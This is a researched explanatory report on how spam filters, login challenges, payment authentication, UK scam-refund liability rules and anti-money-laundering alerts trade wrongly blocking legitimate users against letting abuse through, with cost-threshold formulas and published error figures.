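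In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring large senders to authenticate their email. Kumaran (2023) explained in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that many bulk senders had not secured their systems properly, which let attackers hide among them. Senders of about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts must use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and let people unsubscribe from marketing with one click. Smaller senders need either SPF or DKIM. All senders must keep the share of their messages reported as spam below 0.3%.

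Complaints begin to affect a bulk sender's mail before they reach the 0.3% limit. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, a complaint rate above 0.1% makes the mail less likely to reach the inbox, and the effect is stronger from 0.3%. Above 0.3%, the sender also loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below the limit for seven days in a row. Failing authentication can have a more immediate effect, because Gmail may reject the message or send it to spam.

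Google has since tightened enforcement, stepping up temporary and permanent rejections in November 2025. Apple announced similar requirements in 2024 and Microsoft introduced its own in mid-2025, according to PowerDMARC's *Gmail Enforcement 2025*. Gmail also no longer shows senders a reputation score, according to Mailgun's *How to Troubleshoot Gmail Deliverability With No Reputation Score*. Senders can still see whether they comply with the rules and how many recipients complain.

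The rules have greatly reduced unauthenticated mail. Kumaran reported a 75% fall after Google began requiring some form of authentication in 2022. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* quotes Google figures showing a further 65% reduction after the 2024 rules, or 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages that year. Some of those messages presumably came from legitimate senders with badly configured servers, but the figures don't separate them from spam.

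### Gmail's published error rates

Google has rarely said how much wanted mail Gmail misfiles as spam. Bursztein gave a figure of 0.05% in 2018, which a blog post by Google (2015) had already given as an upper limit. At that rate, someone who gets 20 wanted messages a day would have fewer than four misfiled a year.

Google also said in the 2015 post that spam made up less than 0.1% of the average inbox. This is a share of the inbox, not of all spam, so it isn't a false negative rate. In posts from 2022, 2023 and 2024, Google said that Gmail blocked more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. In 2023 this came to nearly 15 billion blocked messages a day, which implies that up to about 15 million a day still got through. None of those three posts gives a false positive rate.

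An average also hides large differences between kinds of mail. In 2006, the email marketing firm Lyris subscribed to many legitimate newsletters and counted how many failed to reach the inbox. Gmail filtered out 2.97% of them, down from an anomalous 44% the quarter before, and Hotmail filtered out 18.2%, according to Virus Bulletin's *Gmail slashes spam FPs* (2006).

Alaa's *Gmail Inbox Placement Fell 9.4 Points in 2026, Validity Says* reports that the share of companies' mail reaching Gmail inboxes fell from 90.97% in the first quarter to 81.57% in the third, according to data from the email company Validity. These figures look far worse than Google's 2015 figure partly because they include mail that recipients may not have wanted, while Google's covered only wanted mail. The 18% of mail that didn't reach inboxes in the third quarter is therefore not a false positive rate.

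Gmail still examines the text of messages, and a change in how it does this reduced both kinds of error. Spammers replace letters with lookalike symbols, insert invisible characters and misspell words. A classifier that looks words up in a fixed vocabulary may not recognise the altered words. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an encoder that needs no vocabulary. It converts each character's standard computer code into 24 binary digits, and a small neural network turns up to 16 characters into a list of 256 numbers that represents the word. The researchers trained the network on words from 157 languages, deliberately adding typos to most of the words, so that the numbers for a misspelled word are close to those for the correct spelling.

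On ordinary text, classifiers using RETVec were right 88.0% of the time on average, compared with 87.1% for the next best method. They also held up better against typos and deliberately disguised text. Google (2023) reports that switching to RETVec in Gmail raised the spam detection rate by 38% and cut the false positive rate by 19.4%.

This is a good example of hardening a filter without harming legitimate users. Honest people make typos too, so an encoder that handles misspellings should help their mail get through as well as expose disguised spam. The size of the benefit is hard to judge because Google gave only relative changes. A detection rate can rise by 38% only if it starts at 72% or less, so the figure probably describes one of several classifiers rather than Gmail as a whole, which already blocked more than 99.9% of spam.

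Google has since added a large language model trained on phishing, malware and spam. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, says that the model blocks 20% more spam than before, but does not give its effect on the false positive rate.

### The burden on small senders

Sender rules are easiest for large organisations to meet. A company with an email team can spread the work of setting up authentication over millions of messages, while people who run their own mail server do the same work for a handful. Besides authentication, they need an encrypted connection and records that link the server's name to its internet address in both directions. In a survey by Mailgun, an email delivery company, 36.9% of senders were unfamiliar with the 2024 rules, though many low-volume senders had little to change.

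The complaint limit is also harder on small lists. If a club emails 300 members and one reports the message as spam, its complaint rate for the day is 0.33%, which is over the limit. A shop that emails a million people can receive 2,999 complaints and stay under it. According to its FAQ, Google offers help with delivery problems only to bulk senders that meet every requirement, so the club has fewer ways to resolve such problems.

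Honest new senders have no record, and neither do spammers who have just bought a domain. Google's *Email sender guidelines* advise starting with a low volume and increasing it slowly, because a sudden jump can lead Gmail to limit the sender. Starting slowly delays spammers who keep changing domains, but also honest organisations that have just set up their email or moved to a new provider.

Many small organisations use an email service that sends mail for several customers from one internet address, so those customers share a reputation. If one sends spam, the others' reputation with Gmail may suffer, and if the address reaches its sending limit, all of them have to stop sending for a while. The address may also end up on a blocklist, a published list of addresses associated with spam, which makes all mail from it more likely to go to the spam folder. Google does not accept requests from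 email providers to exempt their mail. An honest sender can therefore follow every rule and still lose messages because of another customer. Moving to its own address would solve that problem, but the new address would have no reputation yet.

Google warns that a high complaint rate affects every type of message from a sender, so complaints about a shop's marketing emails can make its receipts or password resets harder to deliver.

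### The dispute over political mail

Political fundraising email is hard to filter because one person can welcome a message that another considers spam. Researchers at North Carolina State University reported in 2022 that, during the 2020 US election, Gmail had sent far more mail from Republican candidates to spam than from Democratic candidates. Outlook and Yahoo sent more Democratic mail to spam, though the difference was smaller. Republicans took the result as evidence that Google was biased against them.

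Google denied this. Kumaran wrote in May 2022 that "misperceptions" had circulated about the filter and that the researchers had since clarified their findings. He stressed that Gmail learns from how users handle their mail. That reasonably answers the charge of deliberate bias, but it doesn't rule out unequal results. If one party's mail draws more complaints, perhaps because its campaigns email more often or buy more addresses, a filter that learns from complaints will block more of it, including messages that some supporters wanted.

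Later that year, the Federal Election Commission allowed Google to run a pilot in which mail from registered campaigns skipped Gmail's usual spam detection. The pilot ended in January 2023. By then, the Republican National Committee had sued Google, claiming that Gmail was sending its fundraising appeals to spam. The commission dismissed a separate Republican complaint in January 2023, and a federal judge in California dismissed the lawsuit that August.

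The argument resumed in 2025, this time over a blocklist. *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026), a New York Post story, reports that a consulting firm told Google in June 2025 that Gmail was marking emails from the Republican fundraising platform WinRed as spam. On September 15, Google stopped using a popular blocklist that had been wrongly flagging them. Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell, two university researchers, estimated that between those dates, first-time WinRed donations from Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo users were 75% below normal. They also found an 83% drop among Outlook users earlier in the year. They estimated the loss over both periods at 142,126 first-time donations, worth $117 million.

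The estimate shows how expensive a shared blocklist can be for one group of senders, but the total should be read with caution. It works out at about $820 per missing donation, which is a lot for a first online gift, so it may include money that the same people would have given later. It also depends on an estimate of what donations would have been without the filtering. And it counts only the campaigns' losses, not the benefit to people who were glad not to get the emails.

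Google returned to the approach it tried in 2022 when it began its Gmail Verified Sender Program on September 8, 2026, less than two months before the midterm elections. *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political* (Horne, 2026) reports that candidates, parties and other political committees can avoid Gmail's usual spam filtering if they meet verification and security requirements and keep their complaint rate below 0.3%. Google measures that rate over 14 days, according to *The BIG Gmail Inbox Shift that Nonprofits Newsletter Writers need to Know* (Gudeman, 2026). Committees that qualify should have far fewer messages wrongly sent to spam, but recipients who don't want those messages will have to unsubscribe or report them. Charities don't qualify, and Gudeman expects their appeals to face more competition in donors' inboxes.

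## Extra checks instead of blocks: logins and card payments

When someone logs in or pays, the operator can ask for more proof before it decides, whereas an email filter has to judge a message without asking the sender anything. *Who Are You?* (Freeman, Jain and colleagues, 2016) describes websites that sort login attempts into good, suspicious and bad, using evidence such as the internet address, the browser and how the account is normally used. It advises challenging or blocking only the most suspicious attempts, because any challenge will stop some legitimate users who are unable or unwilling to complete it.

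A legitimate user logging in from a hotel abroad can look just like a thief with a stolen password. Blocking the login locks the user out, while sending a code to their phone only delays them. An extra check works only if legitimate users can pass it and attackers cannot. Uber made both conditions design principles for its card check, which puts a tiny charge on the card and asks the user for the amount. Fraudsters should fail, and honest users who fail should be able to fix the problem themselves.

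### When a check is worth using

The cost rule can also cover a third option, an extra check. Let g be the share of legitimate users who fail the check or give up, and let s be the share of attackers the check stops. As before, p is the probability that the item is abusive, and C_FP and C_FN are the costs of a false positive and a false negative.

| Action | Expected cost |
| --- | --- |
| Allow | p × C_FN |
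| Question | (1 − p) × g × C_FP + p × (1 − s) × C_FN |
| Block | (1 − p) × C_FP |

Questioning is cheaper than allowing when

p > g × C_FP / (g × C_FP + s × C_FN),

and blocking is cheaper than questioning when

p > (1 − g) × C_FP / ((1 − g) × C_FP + (1 − s) × C_FN).

Suppose a false positive costs 10 and a false negative costs 190, as before, and the check loses 10% of legitimate users and stops 90% of attackers. The operator should then allow anyone whose probability of abuse is below 0.6%, check those between 0.6% and 32%, and block the rest. Without the check, it would block everyone above 5%. Adding the check therefore inconveniences people between 0.6% and 5%, who would otherwise have been allowed through, but gives those between 5% and 32% a chance to avoid being blocked.

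In the example of a million payments, lowering the threshold caught 200 more frauds but blocked 7,992 more legitimate payments. If the operator runs an extra check on these payments instead of blocking them, it stops 180 of the 200 frauds and loses about 800 legitimate payments. That is between four and five legitimate payments lost for each fraud stopped, compared with 40 when the payments are blocked. The total cost of errors falls from 76,980 at the high threshold to about 50,800.

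A check is worth using only if it stops a larger share of attackers (s) than of legitimate users (g). Otherwise, allowing or blocking is always at least as good. The formula leaves out the nuisance to legitimate users who pass the check. An operator that checks millions of people should add it.

### Google's login challenges

Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) measured both shares at Google in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*. They examined how the company's challenges performed in more than 350,000 attempts to hijack accounts. Bots made 300,000 of these attempts. Phishers, who trick people into giving away their passwords, made 50,867, and attackers targeting a particular victim made 453.

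To study legitimate users, the researchers experimented on people logging in from a familiar device or network. Google would normally have let them in without a challenge, but it challenged a random sample, 300,000 times in all. The researchers also studied 300,000 ordinary challenges to people on new devices and networks. Google considered these logins low risk, though some may have been by hijackers.

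| Challenge | Bots stopped | Phishers stopped | Targeted attackers stopped | Users who passed, familiar device or network | Users who passed, new device and network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tap "Yes" on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% | 35% | 38% |
| Enter a code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% | 45% | 62% |
| Enter a code sent to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | – | 22% | 5% |
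| Answer a security question | – | 93% | – | 37% | 48% |
| Give the backup email address | 73% | 68% | – | 48% | 66% |
| Give the phone number on the account | – | 26% | – | 64% | 65% |
| Say where you last logged in | – | 10% | – | 62% | 77% |

(A dash means that there were too few attempts for a useful estimate.)

The phone checks stopped the most attackers, but many legitimate users failed them too, though few by giving a wrong answer. Among people on familiar devices who tried to enter a texted code, 98% got it right, but 25% of those challenged gave up and 28% asked for a different check. Google's summary, *How Effective Is Basic Account Hygiene at Preventing Hijacking?* (2019), reports that 38% of users did not have access to their phone when challenged and 34% could not recall their secondary email address.

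More people could probably have passed the challenge than did in the experiment. To avoid locking anyone out, Google let users skip the challenge after five seconds and let them in even if they answered wrongly, so they had little reason to find their phone.

Tapping "Yes" on a login prompt was safer than entering a texted code, perhaps because the prompt shows the type and location of the device trying to log in. A text message shows only a code, which a victim may type into the phisher's fake page.

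Phishers answered some of the questions correctly more often than legitimate users did. They gave the right phone number 74% of the time, compared with about 65% for the owners, and the right login location 90% of the time, compared with 62–77%. This is probably because phishing pages ask for these details along with the password. Since phishers fail these questions less often than owners do (s is smaller than g), the questions would do more harm than good against phishers if every failure meant a lost user. The questions do stop bots, which mostly have only the password.

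Google therefore picks the strongest challenge the owner should be able to pass, and doesn't let people who fail switch to a weaker kind, because attackers would always choose the weakest. As a result, an owner without their phone may be locked out until they get back to a familiar device or network.

### How long the delay lasts

In the same session, 47.8% of challenged logins succeeded, and 97.3% of challenged users got in within a week. For people on familiar devices who needed only a password, the figures were 89.5% and 95.8%. The challenge therefore delayed about half of the people who faced it but kept few of them out for long. Some of the 2.7% who didn't get in within a week may have been hijackers, or people who rarely use their account.

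Under the formula, the range of users worth checking depends heavily on how many of those who fail later get back in. Suppose an operator with the earlier costs uses texted codes, which stop 96% of phishers. If it counts as lost the 38% of users on new devices who fail at first, it should give the extra check to users whose probability of abuse is between 2% and 45%. If it counts only the 2.1% who fail a phone-based check and are still locked out after a week, the range widens to between 0.1% and 56%.

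These ranges don't include the harm caused by the delay itself, which can be serious for someone who needs a boarding pass from their inbox that morning. They also fit email better than shopping, because people return to a locked mailbox that is theirs, while a shopper who can't pay may buy the same thing elsewhere.

Practice seems to help people pass extra login checks. Among those who had turned on two-factor authentication, which routinely asks for a second proof of identity, 88.2% logged in during the same session. They expected the request and were more likely to have their phone with them. But they had also chosen the extra security, so other people might not do as well.

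Asking everyone for extra verification every time would also add a step to millions of safe logins. *Verify It's You*, a study of 65 people by Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono, found that users considered checks triggered by risk easier to use than equivalent two-factor methods and more secure than a password alone.

### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that should be easy for a person and hard for a program, such as reading distorted letters. It does not show who the user is, so a human thief can solve it as easily as the account's owner. Doerfler and colleagues class it as a hurdle to automation, and note that attackers can get unsuspecting people to solve such hurdles.

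Attackers can also cause account owners to face CAPTCHAs. Some websites require a CAPTCHA after about three wrong passwords for an account. A bot that has used up those guesses moves on to another account, and the first account's owner has to solve a CAPTCHA at the next login. Websites can reduce this problem by exempting computers the owner has logged in from before.

These puzzles have become less effective because AI models can now read distorted text and recognise objects in photographs. As the models improve, the puzzle stops fewer bots, so s falls. The operator can make the puzzle harder, but then more people fail, especially those with poor eyesight, and g rises. Once programs do as well as people, no level of difficulty helps. A code sent to a phone does not have this weakness, because it tests whether the user has the phone rather than whether they can solve a puzzle.

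Google's reCAPTCHA can also work without a puzzle, by scoring how automated each login looks. Most people then have no puzzle to solve, but the score comes from another classifier that can be wrong. Google challenges logins that look automated instead of blocking them, in case one comes from a real person.

### Strong customer authentication in Europe

European law prescribes a challenge for payments, called strong customer authentication. The payer must give at least two of three kinds of proof: something they know, such as a PIN; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For online payments, the resulting code is valid only for a particular amount and payee, so a thief who steals it cannot use it to pay someone else.

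The law allows exemptions, including for contactless payments, small amounts and payees the customer has marked as trusted. In 2024, the check covered about 64% of electronic card payments by value but only 40% by number, according to the EBA and the European Central Bank. Most unchecked payments in shops were contactless.

Within the European Economic Area, card payments without the check had twice the fraud rate of those with it. When the payee's bank or payment company was outside the area, where the law may not require the check, the rate was three times as high by value and four times as high by number of payments.

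The two groups contain different kinds of payment, so this is not an experiment. Providers skip the check partly for payments that look safe, which should lower the fraud rate among unchecked payments. But the checked group includes card and PIN payments in shops, where fraud is rare anyway. The figures are therefore better evidence that the check reduces card fraud than of how much it reduces it.

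For bank transfers, by contrast, checked transfers have a higher fraud rate than exempt ones. The EBA's explanation is that banks tend to check large or risky transfers, while many exempt transfers go between a customer's own accounts or through secure company systems.

With transfers, the account's owner also often passes the check for the thief. Someone who believes a caller from the "fraud department" will approve the payment with their own phone and fingerprint. Such manipulation accounted for 74% of the value of transfer fraud in 2024, up from 65% in 2023. In the formula, s is close to zero for this kind of fraud, however secure the code is. The EBA (2025), which published these figures, warned that new kinds of fraud often work this way or target exempt payments.

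### Skipping the check when risk is low

Under one exemption, a provider may skip the check on an online card payment if its software classifies the payment as low risk and the provider's own fraud rate is low enough.

| Provider's fraud rate | Largest card payment it may leave unchecked |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.13% | €100 |
| Below 0.06% | €250 |
| Below 0.01% | €500 |

A provider with a better classifier can therefore let more of its customers pay without an extra check. The provider is liable for unauthorised payments that it leaves unchecked, which gives it a further reason to be careful. However, the test counts only fraud, so a provider with a fraud rate just above 0.06% could qualify for the €250 limit by refusing more doubtful payments, even if some of them were legitimate.

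Providers used this exemption for about 29% of unchecked online card payments in 2024. Fraud on these payments fell from 0.11% of their value in late 2022 to 0.08% in late 2024. The EBA notes that most kinds of exempt online payment have a higher fraud rate than card payments overall (0.033%), and suggests that fraudsters may be targeting the exemptions. But the overall rate includes payments in shops, so online payments would probably exceed it even if fraudsters ignored the exemptions.

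The EBA's report measures fraud, but not how many honest customers abandon a purchase when asked for proof. Even a few can outweigh the benefit. At a fraud rate of 0.08%, a check that stopped all fraud would save €0.80 on €1,000 of sales. A shop with a 10% profit margin would lose the same amount if 0.8% of its sales fell through. This calculation leaves out the trouble that fraud causes the cardholder, but it explains why shops value the exemption. The check is easier to justify on riskier payments. At a fraud rate of 1%, stopping all fraud would be worth losing up to 10% of sales.

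### The new EU payment rules

The EU is about to replace these rules with a Payment Services Regulation, which was not yet law in early December 2026. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026), citing the Council's voting results, reports that the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) gives the date as 5 November. It also reports that a European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December and that the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. The regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, so probably not before late 2028.

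The revised EU payments regulation keeps the requirement for more than one kind of proof and clarifies the exemptions for low-risk payments, small amounts and trusted payees, according to Zammit and Savona of the law firm WH Partners. The fraud-rate limits could still change, because the EBA has to draft new technical standards on exemptions within a year of the regulation's entry into force, according to Vixio's *Revised EU Payments Regulation Package Moves Closer With Release of Draft Texts*.

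Some of the changes should help legitimate customers pass. According to another law firm's summary, Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR Final Compromise Texts Published*, providers will have to offer free authentication that vulnerable customers can use and that doesn't require owning a smartphone. In the formula, these changes reduce g without making the check easier for a thief.

Other changes deal with customers whom a thief persuades to pass the check. Banks in the euro area already compare the payee's name with the account number before a euro transfer, and the regulation extends this to all credit transfers. Customers will also be able to set spending limits. If they raise a limit by app or phone, the increase will take effect after four hours by default, so a thief who talks them into it cannot empty the account at once. Customers can turn this delay off, but only after a waiting period.

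A delay works better against this kind of fraud than asking for another code. The victim can supply any proof the bank asks for, but during the delay they may see through the story or talk to someone who does. However, customers with a legitimate, urgent payment above their limit also have to wait.

### Wrongly declined card payments

Legitimate payments that a bank or shop refuses are harder to count than fraud, because fraud victims usually complain, while an honest customer whose payment is refused may just try another card. Banks also decline payments for reasons other than suspected fraud, such as an empty account, so the total number of declined payments is a poor measure of false positives.

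Much of the available evidence comes from companies that sell fraud filters. Stripe, for example, reports that Radar wrongly blocked 0.1% of legitimate payments. This figure covers only one company's filter and leaves out refusals by the customer's own bank, but it suggests that wrongly blocked payments may be as common as the fraud that gets through. At the same error rate, filters for European online card payments would refuse about 1,000 of every million legitimate payments. The EBA's figures imply about 680 frauds per million payments that went through.

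Extra checks can make these errors easier to see. When a flagged customer passes, the operator learns that its suspicion was probably wrong and can use the case to correct the classifier. It usually wouldn't learn this if it had blocked the customer outright. But this evidence is unreliable if attackers can also pass the check. If Google had relied on asking for a phone number, it would have recorded about three quarters of the phishers it challenged that way as legitimate users.

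## How liability sets the threshold in finance and public benefits

Under the cost rule, an operator acts against an item when doing so costs less than leaving it alone. The result depends on whose costs are counted, and operators mostly count their own. A law that shifts a loss from the customer to the bank therefore changes the bank's threshold, even if its model, its customers and the criminals stay the same.

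Suppose a bank suspects that a £1,000 transfer is going to a fraudster. Holding a genuine payment costs the bank £10 in staff time and goodwill, and costs the customer £40 in trouble. If the bank lets a fraudulent payment through, the victim loses £1,000 and the bank refunds a share r of it. Counting only its own costs, the bank should hold the payment when the probability of fraud exceeds

10 / (10 + 1,000r).

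| Share the bank refunds | Bank holds the payment above |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | Never |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 1.0% |

If the bank counted everyone's costs, its threshold would be 50/1,050, or 4.8%. A bank that refunds nothing lets too much fraud through. One that refunds everything holds too many genuine payments, but making it also pay the customer's £40 would raise its threshold to 4.8%.

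A rule that penalizes operators for missed fraud but not for false positives should reduce fraud and increase friction for legitimate users. The penalty can be a refund, a fine or a political scandal. AI companies face similar pressure from governments.

### Refunds for scam victims in the UK

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal persuades someone to send the money themselves. UK victims lost £460 million this way in 2023. Some banks had promised refunds under a voluntary code since 2019, but others refunded much less, and the firm that held the criminal's account faced little financial loss.

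That changed on 7 October 2024, when the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) made refunds compulsory for most domestic transfers by consumers, very small businesses and charities. Refunds are capped at £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving firms each pay half. They may deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who were too careless. The PSR had planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry raised concerns, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. The lower limit still covers more than 99% of eligible claims.

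The PSR commissioned a review of the first year, Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026). It found that the value of scams fell by about 21% from the 2023 level, or £73 million a year. Scam losses fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent.

If liability sets the threshold, the firms that took on the most new liability should have improved most, and they did. Before the rule, the worst firms received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their total payments, as the best. The five worst then cut their rates by 52–94%, while the five best cut theirs by at most 23%, and some of them did not improve at all. Firms outside the voluntary code had tended to have the highest rates, which also fits the argument.

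The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group. Firms with unusually high fraud in one period also tend to improve in the next, regardless of the law. But chance alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large, and firms described the same motive in interviews. In Frontier Economics' webinar slides on the review, *Independent evaluation of the PSR’s APP scam policies* (2026), one firm called the refund rule "the main driver behind the investment".

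It is less clear whether the improvement has lasted. Seers reports for Reuters that APP losses rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, according to the trade body UK Finance. UK Finance says its figures differ from those of Frontier Economics because it counts a scam when the firm closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim sends the money. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the 2025 claims probably concern payments made before the rule took effect.

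That explanation works less well for 2026. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that APP losses rose by another 22% and cases by 25% in the first half of the year. About 69% of the cases were purchase scams, where the buyer pays for something that never arrives, and people usually notice that fairly quickly. Frontier Economics had already seen small scams increasing again in mid-2025. The 21% fall is therefore probably a poor guide to 2026. The refund rule may still be working, though, since the UK Finance figures also include international payments and larger businesses, which the rule doesn't cover.

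Victims have got more of their money back since the rule took effect, with firms refunding 65% of the value of APP losses, up from 54% before. PSR (2026) reports a higher figure, 88% for the 18 months to March 2026, because it excludes claims that the rule doesn't cover. Firms rejected only 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer had been careless, so they can rarely avoid liability that way.

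### Holding suspicious payments

The government also gave firms more time to stop payments they might have to refund. Previously, a UK bank had to complete a transfer by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, it has been able to hold a suspicious transfer for up to four business days while it contacts the customer or the police. *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024), a Financial Conduct Authority consultation, says the change would reduce firms' costs by giving them longer to decide whether to block fraudulent payments they would otherwise have to refund.

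A bank that delays a genuine payment owes the customer much less than it would owe a fraud victim. Under the FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), it must cover interest and charges that result directly from the delay, such as a late fee on a credit card. It does not have to cover wider losses, such as a missed investment.

If a £10,000 transfer turns out to be a scam, the sending bank's half of the refund is about £5,000. If a mistaken hold costs the bank £10, then under the cost rule it should hold any such payment with more than a 0.2% chance of being fraudulent. The law does not allow that, because the bank needs reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, based on facts, and the FCA says that a payment being unusual is not enough by itself. The legal test therefore protects customers from a threshold that would suit the bank, provided someone checks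 that banks apply the test.

Nobody has published the figures needed to check this. The FCA planned to measure how many payments firms delayed and then completed, starting with voluntary surveys. But the firms that Frontier Economics studied did not provide comparable data on how often they held payments, how many of those were legitimate or how long customers waited.

The evidence is therefore mostly anecdotal. One firm said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Another worried about businesses that could not pay their staff on time. A third said it held more payments at first but later stopped fewer genuine ones, as one would expect if firms tune a new system over time. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and firms, told the reviewers it received relatively few complaints about delays.

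Customers have little to gain from complaining, so a low number of complaints does not necessarily mean little harm. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6186307* concerns a woman who tried to pay a tradesman a four-figure sum in December 2025. Santander stopped the payment, blocked her online banking and told her to visit a branch, which she did the next day. An investigator concluded that the bank had acted appropriately. In the Service's *DRN-5750606*, another Santander customer complained that the bank would not say what had made his payment look suspicious. The investigator did not recommend upholding that complaint either. If a bank can defend itself by showing that it followed its procedures, it loses very little from a false positive.

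Liability is not the only influence on the threshold. UK banks say they restrict crypto payments, even though the refund rule doesn't cover payments to crypto exchanges. They block or delay about 40% of crypto transactions, according to an industry survey reported by Payment Expert (2026), though the industry has an interest in a high number. Banks may be trying to protect customers from crypto scams, whose value rose from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, or to avoid other trouble.

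### Was the extra friction worth it?

Frontier Economics estimated the benefits of the UK policy at £73 million a year and the extra costs to firms at £44–56 million, for a net gain of £17–29 million. Its slides list the harm to customers from friction among the costs but give no figure for it.

That harm could cancel the gain. If each mistaken hold costs a customer £10, it would take between 1.7 million and 2.9 million mistaken holds a year, which is fewer than one in 1,700 of the more than five billion payments the UK's Faster Payments system handles annually. The true number of mistaken holds may be far lower, but nobody outside the banks can tell without their data.

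Some of the fraud has also moved. Losses from international scams, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. When Frontier Economics counts the £39 million increase as a cost of the policy and adds £18 million in benefits from prevented scams that victims would not have reported yet, the policy's net effect ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Counting the whole increase probably overstates the policy's cost, since international fraud might have grown anyway.

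The strongest argument for strict liability is that scammers look for the easiest place to receive money. If a few firms open accounts carelessly, every other bank's customers are at risk, and those firms have no financial reason to change until they share the loss. The policy seems to have worked best on this problem.

In the first half of 2026, 58% of APP cases started on online platforms and 16% on phone networks, but the UK refund rule doesn't make either pay. Banks now apply the same liability argument to these companies, and UK Finance wants technology and telecoms companies to contribute to the cost of prevention. By that argument, contributing would probably make platforms stricter about advertisers and sellers, including some honest ones. The PSR planned to consult in December 2026 on changes to its own policy, according to its roadmap (PSR, 2026).

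### Money-laundering alerts

Banks must also look for customers who are laundering money, where the two errors have even more unequal consequences. In the UK, bank staff who fail to report a suspicion can go to prison for up to five years. In the United States, TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion, after leaving 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for six years. By contrast, American law protects banks from lawsuits by customers they report, and forbids them to tell those customers about the report.

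Under these rules, a bank should raise an alert on very weak evidence. Consultants and software companies often say that 90–95% of the resulting alerts are false, usually without citing any data. In a 2018 commentary for Reuters, Joshua Fruth estimated, from experience rather than measurement, that it was not uncommon for banks to close 95% of alerts at the first review, and that about 98% never led to a report to the authorities.

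A survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, offers firmer evidence. The 19 participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. About 96% of alerts therefore did not lead to a report, which is close to the popular figure. The institute was campaigning for lighter rules, but its counts are plausible.

The industry calls this 96% a "false positive rate", but if a bank flags 10,000 of its million customers and reports 400 of those, it has flagged only about 1% of its legitimate customers. Both percentages also depend on the bank's own judgement, because a report records a suspicion and an analyst may mistakenly close an alert about a real criminal.

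Police seldom tell banks whether a report was useful. Among the surveyed banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up request from law enforcement. If that rate held for all reports, about one alert in 600 would lead to a request. However, investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank, so the rate of requests understates the reports' value.

Most false alerts do customers no direct harm, because an analyst closes them without the customer knowing. Customers are harmed when the bank starts asking questions, freezes the account or decides the customer isn't worth the risk. UK banks closed about 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 in 2016–17, according to FCA figures released under freedom of information law. These totals do not show how many of the customers were innocent, and factors other than money-laundering rules may also have contributed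 to the rise.

Banks still have a clear incentive to close a suspicious account rather than investigate it. A customer who earns the bank £50 a year hardly covers the cost of an hour of an analyst's time, let alone a share of a billion-dollar fine. Losing the account, however, may leave that customer with nowhere to receive wages. The UK has started to give customers some protection. For contracts made from 28 April 2026, providers must generally give 90 days' notice and a reason before closing an account, with exceptions where they suspect serious crime.

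Compulsory refunds give banks another reason to close accounts, because a bank whose customer receives scam money may now have to pay half the victim's refund. Firms told Frontier Economics that they had frozen and closed more accounts suspected of receiving stolen money. The review nonetheless concluded that the risk of honest people losing access to banking was limited, partly because several large banks said they had not needed to change their checks much.

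Better software can reduce the number of false alerts. Google said in 2023 that its system had helped HSBC find two to four times as much suspicious activity while cutting the number of alerts by more than 60%. If HSBC's precision had started at 4%, these changes would have raised it to at least 20%. The figures come from the seller and a customer, but they describe a large reduction in both false alerts and missed suspicious activity.

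Fear of liability can delay such improvements. If a bank replaces its old rules and then misses a case they would have caught, a regulator may ask why it made the change. American regulators addressed this concern in December 2018 by telling banks that a failed trial of new technology would not in itself lead to criticism.

The TD Bank case also shows why regulators are strict. One laundering network moved more than $470 million through the bank, mostly as large cash deposits, and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. If other banks turn such customers away, a lax bank gets their business, and heavy fines make that business less attractive. The fines may prevent a good deal of crime that counts of useful alerts don't include.

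### California's unemployment benefits

Public agencies answer to politicians and funders for their mistakes, although they don't lose profits. When the pandemic began in 2020, California's Employment Development Department (EDD) was under pressure to pay unemployed people quickly. Much of the money came from temporary federal programmes, one of which let self-employed people vouch for their own lost income. Criminals took advantage, and in November 2020 prosecutors announced that people had claimed benefits in the names of thousands of prisoners. By January 2021 the state had confirmed that about 10% of the $114 billion it had paid was fraudulent.

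The EDD then reversed course. Around the end of 2020, it stopped payments on 1.1 million claims that screening software had flagged and told the claimants to prove their identity. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office later reported that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate. The precision of the flags was therefore at most 45%, and may have been lower because some genuine claimants presumably gave up or could not complete the check.

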